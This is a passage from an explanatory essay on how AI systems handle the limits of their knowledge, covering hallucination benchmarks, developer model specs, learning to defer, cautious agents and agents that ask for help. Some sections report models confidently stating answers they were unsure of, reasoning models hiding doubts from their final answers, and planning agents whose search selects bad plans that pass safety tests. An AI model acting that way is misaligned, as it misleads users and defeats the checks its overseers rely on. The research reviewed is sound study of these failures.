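In November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero. Claude 4.1 Opus came first with 4.8. Grok 4 and GPT-5 each answered more questions correctly (39%), but of the remaining questions, Grok 4 answered 64% wrongly and GPT-5 81%, rather than declining to answer. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model that refused every question would have scored zero and come fourth.

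The table follows some of the later leaders. The two rates marked "about" are calculated from the other two columns.

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 48% | 4.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53% | 88% | 13 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 55% | about 49% | 33 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 65.4% | 63.6% | 43 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67.2% | 72.6% | 43 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (new question set) | 79% | about 57% | 67 |

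Gemini 3 Pro took the lead later in November by answering more questions correctly. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports that its hallucination rate was the same as that of its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, improved by giving fewer wrong answers. A later version of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard lists accuracy at 56% for Gemini 3 Pro and 55% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, yet the net score rose by 20 points to 33. Gemini 3.1 Pro must therefore have been wrong on 22% of all questions, or about half of those it didn't get right. Google had cut the hallucination rate sharply without adding knowledge, which is strong evidence that a model's knowledge and its hallucination rate can change separately.

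Anthropic's models moved the other way in 2026. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Opus 5 was 7 points more accurate than Opus 4.8, but that its hallucination rate had risen by 14 points to 50%. Fable 5.1 followed in September and attempted 93.4% of the questions (Artificial Analysis, 2026). It answered 67.2% correctly and 23.8% (0.726 × 32.8) incorrectly, and both figures were 1.8 points higher than Fable 5's. If a right answer earns one point and an error loses one, both models score 43.4 per hundred questions. If an error lost three points, Fable 5 would score −0.6 and Fable 5.1 would score −4.2.

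In October 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced the question set with version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The company dropped the questions that had become too easy and the 600 it had published, added new ones, and corrected others. Most models score lower on the new set, and scores on the two sets are not directly comparable.

As of December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 leads Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* with 79% accuracy and a net score of 67. The difference implies that it answers about 12% of the questions wrong, which is 57% of the 21% it doesn't get right. Because the published figures are rounded, the true rate could be between 51% and 63%. The same arithmetic reproduces Fable 5.1's published score, so the method is sound.

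Fable 5.2's rate is therefore probably higher than the 48% that Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) announcement gave for Claude 4.1 Opus. The best net score rose from 4.8 to 67 because the leading model answered far more questions correctly, not because it declined more often when it lacked the right answer. Someone who asks both models the same questions would still get far fewer wrong answers from Fable 5.2, about 12% compared with about 31%.

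Small differences between these figures mean little. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much* reported a net score of 40 and a hallucination rate of 55% for Fable 5 at launch, both lower than the September figures. The results also describe a product rather than a single model, because Anthropic sends requests to another model when its safety filters flag them. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that this happened on 9% of the questions for Fable 5 at launch.

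### Knowing most and overstepping least

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate on version 1.1, at 4%. Three settings of Fable 5.2 hold the top places, so Gemini's net score can't be above 64. Its accuracy is therefore at most about 66%, well below Fable 5.2's.

If Carbon were right on 65% of the questions, it would be wrong on 1.4%. For every hundred questions, Fable 5.2 would give 14 more right answers than Carbon and about 10.6 more wrong ones. Carbon would be the better choice if a wrong answer does more than about 1.3 times as much harm as a right answer does good.

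However, a low rate doesn't show that a model knows much. The tiny LFM3-1.7B has the third-lowest rate, 8%, after two Gemini 4 models. On the old questions, another tiny model, MiniCPM5-1B, ranked first on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard with 1%. Models that small can't store many facts that only an expert would know, so they must get such low rates by declining to answer nearly every question. The table compares Fable 5.2 with two invented models.

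| Per 100 questions | Right | Wrong | Partially right or withheld | Net score | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79 | 12 | 9 | 67 | 57% |
| An expert that rarely guesses | 60 | 1.6 | 38.4 | 58.4 | 4% |
| A model that refuses nearly everything | 2 | 3.9 | 94.1 | −1.9 | 4% |

The hallucination rate can also rise when a model gets better. Suppose Fable 5.2 learned the answers to five of the nine questions in the fourth column and changed in no other way. It would still make 12 errors, but out of 16 questions instead of 21, so its rate would rise from 57% to 75%. Artificial Analysis counts accuracy for 10% of its Intelligence Index and the hallucination rate for 5%, so learning those five answers would lower the model's index by about 0.4 points.

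People who expect more capable models to show more restraint could also object that Fable 5.2 and Claude 4.1 Opus fail on different questions. The questions Fable 5.2 still can't answer correctly may include many whose answers it has partly learned, which makes a wrong guess more likely. A fairer test would compare two models on facts that neither has learned. The comparison between the two Gemini 3 models comes close to this, since their accuracy was nearly the same, and they behaved very differently.

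Comparisons across many models also suggest that the traits are separate. The Decoder reports that accuracy on the benchmark rises strongly with model size, but the hallucination rate does not follow size. In the first results, Llama 3.1 405B had a better net score than newer, generally stronger models such as Kimi K2 Thinking because it guessed less.

### What developers report

Claude Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions without search, according to its system card, the report Anthropic published with the model. It gives more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score is slightly lower. In outside tests, Artificial Analysis found the same pattern in Fable 5 and 5.1, the public versions with safeguards.

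The card for Opus 5 is more worrying because Anthropic found "a surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. A lack of self-knowledge can't explain those cases, which are further evidence that a model can represent uncertainty without acting on it.

*Honesty & Hallucinations* summarises the results of an earlier model, Mythos Preview, on 100Q-Hard, Anthropic's internal set of difficult questions. The model got 60.1% right, was unsure on 12.9% and got 27.0% wrong. It got far more right than Opus 4.6, which scored 41%, but it was still wrong, rather than unsure, on about 68% of the questions it didn't get right.

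Restraint sometimes improves from one model to the next. Anthropic reports that Sonnet 5, one of its smaller models, hallucinates markedly less than Sonnet 4.6. Taken together, these cards don't show restraint steadily improving or worsening.

### Questions without a straight answer

Every AA-Omniscience question has an answer, so the benchmark can't show whether a model notices that a question is faulty. *AbstentionBench*, which Polina Kirichenko and colleagues at Meta published in June 2025, tests this with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. It covers six situations:

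- Nobody knows the answer.
- The question rests on a false premise.
- The answer may have changed since the model's training.
- The answer depends on personal opinion.
- The background information lacks a necessary detail.
- It isn't clear what the user wants to know.

For example, a dog's owner asks how much prednisone to give the dog, which has been prescribed 5 mg per kilogram. Nobody can answer without knowing the dog's weight. The researchers made similar mathematics and science questions by deleting everything before the final question in ordinary exam problems.

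The 20 models tested included GPT-4o, o1, Gemini 1.5 Pro and several sizes of Llama. The main measure was the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained. Some models abstained on nearly all of one set of questions that nobody can answer, and some almost never abstained on a set of medical questions with missing details. Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters did hardly any better than the version with 8 billion. Higher accuracy was associated with better abstention on the mathematics problems but worse abstention on questions whose answers had changed.

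Kirichenko and colleagues compared two models trained to reason at length, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1, with the models they were made from. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average, even on mathematics and science. They often made up information that was missing from a problem, although working through the problem might be expected to reveal the gap. Letting s1.1 reason for up to 4,096 tokens instead of 512 raised its accuracy, but it abstained just as often on one set of problems and less often on another.

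The reasoning often contained doubts that were missing from the final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) also concludes that reasoning models can internally distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones but don't indicate which is which. This resembles the behavior of the models that used about twice as many reasoning tokens on facts they didn't know but still answered wrongly.

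The study compared each reasoning model with the model it was trained from, so the results are good evidence that the training caused the decline. But the comparison covers only two reasoning models, both now old, and the results were mixed when the researchers varied how long OpenAI's o1 reasoned. A prompt that listed the situations in which to abstain made models abstain more, with little increase in needless abstention, so the models must already have been able to recognise many of the faulty questions. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore go further than their results when they describe the failure as a fundamental inability to reason about uncertainty.

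More recent results don't settle whether reasoning still has this effect. On AA-Omniscience v1.1, raising Fable 5.2's effort setting from high to max increased its accuracy from 77% to 79% and its net score from 64 to 67, so the extra right answers didn't come with extra errors. But that test contains no faulty questions. Gemini 3.6 Flash gave explanations for PhantomBench's invented terms about as often as the older Gemini 2.5 Pro did.

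### Stale facts and missing caveats

People also ask chatbots about rules that change or vary from place to place. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, tests chatbots' answers to such questions in a series that began in October 2026 with *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*. For ten weeks, Full Fact's staff asked leading models the same 22 questions every day, on subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. They scored the answers on whether they were factual, current, consistent, balanced, and open about sources and uncertainty.

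Many answers were reliable, and no model repeated the central false claims behind the more sensitive questions. But chatbots sometimes presented outdated information, such as old policies or figures, as current. Several also gave a single answer where the rules differ between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. Even if a rule is correct for England, a model that states it without saying where it applies claims more than the rule supports. In a few cases, models gave inconsistent answers to the same question.

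Twenty-two questions are too few to show how common such failures are, but they show that a high AA-Omniscience score would not rule them out. Jackson and colleagues used an agent to rewrite ambiguous questions until each had only one right answer. For example, the agent changed a question about "which case" dealt with a point of contract law to ask about a Privy Council case from 2020. A user who doesn't know that the rules vary won't supply that kind of detail. Fewer than 2% of the original questions depended on information that first became available in 2025, the year of the test.

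Other audits of public information also don't show that more capable models are more cautious. The Open Data Institute tested models on questions about British public services and found high levels of inconsistency. Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services* reports that smaller models often did about as well as large ones. In a 2025 audit of false claims in the news, NewsGuard found that chatbots answered every prompt and were wrong 35% of the time. A year earlier, they had declined some prompts.

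### What short questions leave out

None of these tests fully measures how a model expresses doubt. AA-Omniscience counts a question as not attempted only if the model gives no answer. "Probably 28.0, but check a table" would count as an error, just like "28.0" alone, although the first reply is much less likely to mislead. AbstentionBench counts caveats as a form of abstention, so a similar reply to one of its faulty questions could count as a success. In Humanity's Last Exam, which Artificial Analysis also runs, models give a confidence score with each answer, but the company's headline result is the share of right answers.

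Long answers give a model more chances to overstep. If a report contains 50 independent claims and each has a 98% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is 36%. Artificial Analysis runs a test of 120 legal tasks in which a document gets no credit if it contains a material hallucination. AA-Briefcase, its test of long office projects, is less strict about sources. The judges see the finished document but not the files it cites, and are told to check only that citations are present, specific and well formed. A convincing citation could therefore pass even if the file doesn't support the claim.

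Most people can also let a model search the web, which AA-Omniscience doesn't allow. Google DeepMind (2025) tests answers from memory and answers with search separately. Between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, the error rate fell by 35% when the models answered from memory and by 55% when they could search, even though the hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience hadn't changed. A model that guesses readily from memory may therefore be much more reliable when it can look things up.

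A model that can search still needs self-knowledge, because it has to recognise when it needs to search and know what to search for. Artificial Analysis gives the example of a question about "MCP", which in context clearly means Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI models to other software. A model that takes it to mean "Multi Client Persistence" will search for the wrong thing.

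## What a system should do past the boundary

Declining to answer is only one of the things a system can do when it reaches the limit of its knowledge. If a dog's owner asks about a dose and leaves out the dog's weight, the system can ask for the weight. It can look up a stranger's birthday, and it can send a photograph of a Soviet tank under cloud to someone who knows tanks. Each response has its own cost:

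| Response | Works best when | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | An error would do serious harm and no other response is available | The user loses any right answer the system had |
| Answer with stated doubt | The user can check the answer | The user may ignore the doubt, or reject a right answer |
| Ask a clarifying question | The user has the missing information | Delay, and nobody may be there to reply |
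| Look the matter up | Someone has written the answer down | Time, and errors in the source |
| Pass the case to a person | The person is likelier to be right | The person's time and mistakes |
| Act in a way that is safe under every live hypothesis | Such an action exists | Usually a less useful result |

Chow's rule puts a single price on abstaining. With several responses available, a system has to compare the expected loss from each. In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) gives the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the user wants the files sorted and a 40% chance that they want them deleted. With invented losses, the choice looks like this:

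| Action | Loss if the user wants sorting | Loss if the user wants deletion | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the files | 100 | 0 | 60 |
| Do nothing | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Sort the files into folders | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| Ask, then do what the user wants | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Asking is best here. If the user is in a meeting and the delay raises the loss from asking to 8, sorting is better, because the user can still delete the files later. But sorting is safe only under the two hypotheses the system considered. If another program needs the files to stay where they are, sorting them will break that program.

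### What developers ask of their models

The first Model Spec (OpenAI, 2024) ranked the possible outcomes of a question from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. Suppose these are worth 1, 0.8, 0, −0.5 and −2 points. A hedged answer is then better than no answer when the chance of being right is above 38%, and a confident answer is better than a hedged one when it is above 88%. The option of stating doubt therefore turns Chow's one threshold into two. Both thresholds depend on how much worse each outcome is than the next, which the ranking doesn't specify.

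Later versions deal more with agents, which take actions as well as answer questions. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company added in September 2025 that agents should stay within a scope of autonomy the user has agreed to, prefer reversible actions, and disclose irreversible ones. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) adds that agents should fill in details the user left out while carefully controlling side effects. In August 2026, OpenAI added a section, "Be clear about capabilities and limits," and clarified how models should handle false premises.

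OpenAI's current Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't explicitly address. One of the Spec's five values is honesty and transparency, which includes being truthful about what the model is uncertain about, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. He also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. This is a serious weakness in guidance for models near the boundary of their knowledge, because the cases there are the difficult ones.

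Anthropic's equivalent document, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), asks for much the same honesty but gives more attention to the harm caution can do. It says Claude models should acknowledge uncertainty or lack of knowledge when it is relevant, convey no more and no less confidence than they have, and ask for clarification when a request is genuinely ambiguous. But it also lists needless caveats, vague answers and asking more questions than a simple task requires as faults. Refusing never breaks one of the constitution's absolute prohibitions, but it can still fail the user, and the document says that unhelpfulness is "never trivially 'safe'".

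Askell and Carlsmith also discuss an agent that discovers what looks like a massive fraud during a task. The agent may not know whether there is an innocent explanation or whether someone is already investigating, and somebody may have planted the evidence to provoke it. Askell and Carlsmith therefore favour raising concerns or declining to continue over more drastic steps. Objecting does limited harm if the fraud turns out not to be real, so this advice suits an agent that still has several plausible explanations.

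Both companies describe how they intend their models to behave, and both concede that the models don't always behave that way. For example, Anthropic found that Opus 5 confidently gave answers it was unsure of.

### How people respond to stated doubt

Stating doubt helps only if people take it into account. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Sunnie Kim and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions, most of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the engine's answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less often and got more questions right. They seemed to improve because they followed fewer of its wrong answers, though they still followed some. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant.

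In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), Mark Steyvers and colleagues found that people who read a model's usual explanations overestimated the accuracy of its answers. Longer explanations made people more confident, even though the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the explanations' wording to match the model's internal confidence, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

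These experiments are good evidence that wording can change how much people rely on an answer, but they don't show that hedging every answer would help. The benefit depends on the system expressing doubt more often when it is wrong than when it is right. If every answer carries the same warning, the warning doesn't help readers tell which answers are wrong.

### Handing over when a person is likelier to be right

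A system that passes on every case below a fixed confidence threshold can make results worse, because the person may find those cases even harder. In learning to defer, the system also estimates how likely the person is to be right. David Madras, Toniann Pitassi and Richard Zemel introduced the idea under that name in 2018. If c is the cost of the person's time, measured in errors, the system should hand over a case when

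P(person is right) − P(system is right) > c.

Here is an invented example with 1,000 X-rays:

| Kind of film | Number | System right | Radiologist right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 500 | 98% | 95% |
| Faint | 300 | 75% | 70% |
| Taken on unusual equipment | 200 | 85% | 97% |

The system alone gets 885 films right, and the radiologist alone gets 879. With a threshold of 80%, the system would pass the faint films to the radiologist and keep the rest. Together they would get 870 right, fewer than either alone. If the system passed only the films from unusual equipment to the radiologist, they would get 909 right.

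Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag showed in 2020, in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, how to train a network to do this. The network has one output for each label and one extra output for "defer". Its training data include both the correct label and the person's answer. The loss for each example is

−log(share given to the correct label) − [1 if the person was right, otherwise 0] × log(share given to "defer").

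With enough data and a flexible enough network, each label's share becomes proportional to the chance that the label is correct, and the share for "defer" becomes proportional to the chance that the person is right. For a faint film, the best label gets 0.75/1.70, or 44%, and "defer" gets 0.70/1.70, or 41%, so the system labels the film itself. For a film from unusual equipment, the best label gets 43% and "defer" gets 49%, so the system hands the film to the person.

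The method learns the person's strengths from past cases, so it has the same trouble with new kinds of case as any other classifier. If no film in the training data came from the unusual equipment, the system would have no record of its own accuracy or the radiologist's on those films. People also aren't always good judges. In the talk for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Taylor gives the example of a story that an AI system has plagiarised. Copying a text can be easier than detecting the copy, because the judge has to search a much larger pool of sources. Taylor suggests that the system should also produce a report to help the judge, though a misleading report could cause the same problem.

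### Treating the unknown as an opportunity or a danger

An agent that doesn't know what an action will do has to decide whether to try it. Walsh, Hewlett and Morrison, in *Blending Autonomous Exploration and Apprenticeship Learning*, compare two ways to interpret "I don't know". An optimistic agent assumes the unknown action leads to the highest possible reward, so it tries the action and learns from the result. A pessimistic agent assumes the action will fail and avoids it, so it may never learn anything new without a teacher. But exploring alone can take a long time. An agent may need 2ⁿ attempts to open a lock with an n-digit binary code that a teacher could show it once.

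Their agent explores what it can learn efficiently by itself and relies on a teacher for the rest. Before each attempt, it reports the score it expects to get, U. If the teacher's own strategy has an expected score of V, the teacher gives a demonstration only when

U < V − ε(k − 1)/k,

where ε is the shortfall that the designer will accept and k, which is at least 2, reflects how accurate the agent's estimates have to be. With V = 100, ε = 10 and k = 2, the teacher steps in if the agent expects less than 95. An agent that expects too much gets no demonstration and learns from its disappointment. The number of demonstrations therefore depends only on how often the agent underestimates a good strategy.

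Letting an overconfident agent learn from its mistakes makes sense only if it can recover from them. In 2020 Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter proposed an agent for the opposite case in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*. It keeps a collection of world models, each of which predicts what will happen and how much reward will follow, and updates their probabilities as it learns. It then works as follows:

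1. Take the most probable models, in order, until their combined probability exceeds a number β between 0 and 1.
2. Score each plan by the lowest expected reward that any of those models gives it.
3. Find the plan with the best such score.
4. Defer to a mentor, such as a human, if the mentor seems likely to do better than that score. Otherwise, follow the plan.

Suppose there are three models and two plans, and rewards run from 0 to 1:

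| World model | Probability | Bold plan | Cautious plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| B | 15% | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| C | 5% | 0 | 0.1 |

An agent that averaged over the models would choose the bold plan, which scores 0.75 on average against 0.56 for the cautious plan. With β = 0.9, the pessimistic agent considers models A and B and chooses the cautious plan, whose worst score is 0.5. With β = 0.96, it also considers C, and the worst score falls to 0.1. If it expects the mentor to achieve 0.4, it now defers to the mentor.

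Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least about as well as the mentor, while its chance of deferring falls towards zero. They also prove that, if β is high enough, the agent is very unlikely ever to cause a kind of event that has never happened before. Past data can't rule out a model in which the world works normally until that event happens and reward then stops forever. If the agent still considers such a model, any plan that causes the event gets a very low score, even if the designer never listed the event as dangerous.

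The result assumes that the collection contains the true world model, and that the models predicting disaster are probable enough for the agent to include them. The agent is also an idealisation that no real computer could run. Its protection ends once something has a precedent, so a mentor who does something dangerous without bad consequences can teach the agent that the action is acceptable.

### Asking less and less often

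Benjamin Plaut, Hanlin Zhu and Stuart Russell obtained a guarantee under different assumptions in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, first released in 2024. In each round the agent sees a situation and either acts or asks a mentor what to do. An action's payoff is its chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, so the agent's chance of getting through all the rounds is the product of the payoffs. With a 99.9% chance in each round, the agent has only a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 rounds. To have a 99% chance of surviving them all, it needs about 99.999% in each.

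They first prove that, in general, an agent must either keep asking its mentor for help in a fixed share of rounds or be nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. This is because the safe action could change unpredictably from one small region of situations to the next, so the mentor's action in one region would not show what is safe in the others.

Two assumptions avoid this result. The mentor's behaviour must follow some rule from a class simple enough to learn under standard conditions. And advice must carry over between similar situations: if the mentor's action in situation s′ is used in situation s, its chance of avoiding catastrophe may be lower than that of the mentor's own choice in s by at most

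L × distance between s and s′,

where L is a constant. If L is 0.001 and the distance is 2, borrowing the action adds at most 0.2 percentage points of risk. The agent learns which rule the mentor seems to follow, and asks when that rule recommends an action that it has never seen the mentor take in a similar situation. It also asks at random now and then, to keep learning.

As the number of rounds grows, the share in which the agent asks approaches zero, and so does the gap between its chance of avoiding catastrophe and the mentor's. The guarantee therefore allows many requests in total, as long as they become rarer. The guarantee also depends on a measure of distance that tracks danger. Two photographs or two computer commands can be nearly identical but need opposite responses, which makes L so large that the guarantee is useless in practice. Covering the possible situations also takes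 far more examples when each situation has many independent features.

The agent in that paper can't affect which situations come next. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to settings where actions have lasting consequences. The agent's requests for help again become rarer over time.

### A robot that asks which bowl

Allen Ren and colleagues tested a more practical method on real and simulated robots in *Robots That Ask For Help*, from 2023. Suppose someone tells a robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and there is a metal bowl and a plastic bowl on the counter. Their method, KnowNo, has four steps:

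1. A language model proposes several possible actions as a multiple-choice list, which also includes "an option not listed here".
2. The model gives each option a probability.
3. The robot keeps every option above a threshold, which the designers set by conformal prediction on earlier scenarios with known answers.
4. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks a person.

If both bowls pass the threshold, the robot asks which one to use. If only the plastic bowl does, it goes ahead.

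The designers choose how often the robot should succeed, such as on 85% of tasks. If the person always picks the right option when asked, the robot can choose wrongly only when the right option is missing from its set, which happens in at most 15% of tasks. For a plan with several steps, the method scores the whole plan by the lowest probability the model gives to any correct step, so a plan whose correct steps get 0.9, 0.6 and 0.8 scores 0.6. Setting the threshold from these scores makes the guarantee apply to the whole plan instead of to each step.

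Ren and colleagues report that KnowNo reduced the human help needed by 10% to 24%, depending on the setting, compared with the other methods they tried. The guarantee doesn't limit how often the robot asks for help, so a robot with an uninformative language model would meet the target by asking about nearly everything. The guarantee also assumes that new tasks come from the same source as the earlier scenarios, and it covers the choice of action but not whether the robot drops the bowl. Like other conformal guarantees, it holds only on average, so all the failures could come from one unusual kind of kitchen.

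### Language-model agents that ask or stop

Recent language-model agents have no guarantee of this kind, and the evidence about them is mostly experimental. In *Interactive Agents to Overcome Ambiguity in Software Engineering* (2025), Sanidhya Vijayvargiya and colleagues gave coding agents problem descriptions with important details removed. The agents did much better when they could question a simulated user, but they had trouble telling complete descriptions from incomplete ones, so they often misjudged when to ask.

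In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, also from 2025, Vamshi Krishna Bonagiri and colleagues told 12 language models to quit simulated tasks if they weren't confident that they could continue safely. The tasks involved tools such as email and banking. On a scale from 0 to 3, these instructions raised the average safety score by 0.39 and lowered the helpfulness score by 0.03. This suggests that the models could recognise many of the dangerous situations but didn't stop unless told to. Language models simulated the tools and graded the results, so the figures may not carry over to real accounts.

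When an agent stops can matter as much as whether it stops. Askell and Carlsmith compare an agent with a surgeon, who should decline an operation rather than stop partway through. An agent that quits after moving half of a company's records may leave them in a worse state than if it had finished or never started. Agents can reduce this problem by looking for missing information before their first irreversible step.

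Anthropic reported in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) that, in actual use, its coding agent, Claude Code, stopped to ask for clarification on the most complex tasks more than twice as often as people interrupted it. This shows that the agent asks more when tasks are harder, but not whether it asks about the right things.

### What search does to a boundary test

An agent that plans usually considers many options and picks the one with the highest score. This makes a test of its boundary much less reliable than the test's error rate suggests. Suppose the agent considers 1,000 plans, of which 900 are bad. A test wrongly passes 1% of bad plans and correctly passes 95% of good ones. On average, 9 bad plans and 95 good ones pass. If the test's errors are independent, the chance that at least one bad plan passes is

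1 − 0.99⁹⁰⁰ = 99.99%.

How often the agent then chooses a bad plan depends on the scores. If bad plans score about the same as good ones, the winner will be bad about 9% of the time (9 in 104). But a plan may score well because it is bad, as when an agent saves money by skipping a safety check. Suppose the scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 10, averaging 50 for good plans and 70 for bad ones. The best of the 95 good plans will score about 75, and the best of the 9 bad ones about 85. The agent will usually choose a bad plan, even though the test rejected 99% of the bad plans.

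A test on random inputs measures how often a typical bad plan passes, but the agent acts on the one plan a search selected. To keep the chance that any of the 900 bad plans passes below 1%, the error rate would have to be about 1 in 90,000. To be 95% confident of that, testers would need to try roughly 270,000 random bad plans without an error. Trying 1,000 without an error would show only that the rate was probably below 0.3%, which could still let through nearly three of the 900.

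Searching can also find errors that random testing would almost never reveal. Taylor's talk for MIRI cites an image that a classifier correctly labelled a panda with 57% confidence. After researchers made a tiny, carefully chosen change to it, the classifier labelled it a gibbon with 99% confidence. Taylor expects such cases to become more common and more hazardous as systems search a wider range of solutions than people would consider.

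Testers should therefore run the agent's own search and check the plans it selects. Limiting the search also helps. The talk mentions a system that stops once it finds a plan with, say, a 99.9% chance of success. In the example above, an agent that took the first plan to pass the test would choose a bad one about 9% of the time, regardless of the scores. A second test with independent errors would cut the expected number of bad plans that pass from 9 to 0.09, but one that made the same errors would remove none. Conservative planning has the same weakness if the agent can search for a dangerous plan that looks ordinary.

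The calculation is less worrying for a system that only answers questions, since users don't usually search for inputs that will fool the system. It applies again when a system writes many candidate answers and picks the one a scoring model rates highest.

### Too many questions

People stop paying attention to warnings that are usually unnecessary, so making the system ask more often can backfire. In a 2006 review of hospital prescribing systems, Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts.

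A designer can't judge a policy for when an agent should ask its user questions without knowing how people will respond to them. Suppose, with invented figures, that an agent takes 100 steps, two of which are dangerous. If it asks about all 100, and the user gets so tired of the questions that they read only 10% of them carefully, the user will catch 0.2 dangerous steps on average. If it asks about only ten, including one of the dangerous ones, and the user reads 90% of the questions carefully, the user will catch 0.9 on average, even though the agent never asks about the other dangerous step.

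People can also turn off a system's requests for approval. Anthropic's study of autonomy found that new users of Claude Code let it act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, so many of them were probably still watching. Watching and interrupting can work for a person who understands the task and can undo a mistake, but it protects poorly against a step that causes immediate harm.

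Making more actions safe is often better than asking about them. In 2025 Anthropic let Claude Code work inside a sandbox, which restricts the files and websites it can reach. The company reported that this reduced permission requests by 84% in its own use. Within those limits the agent can act on a wrong guess without doing much harm, so it can ask only before steps that would take it outside them.
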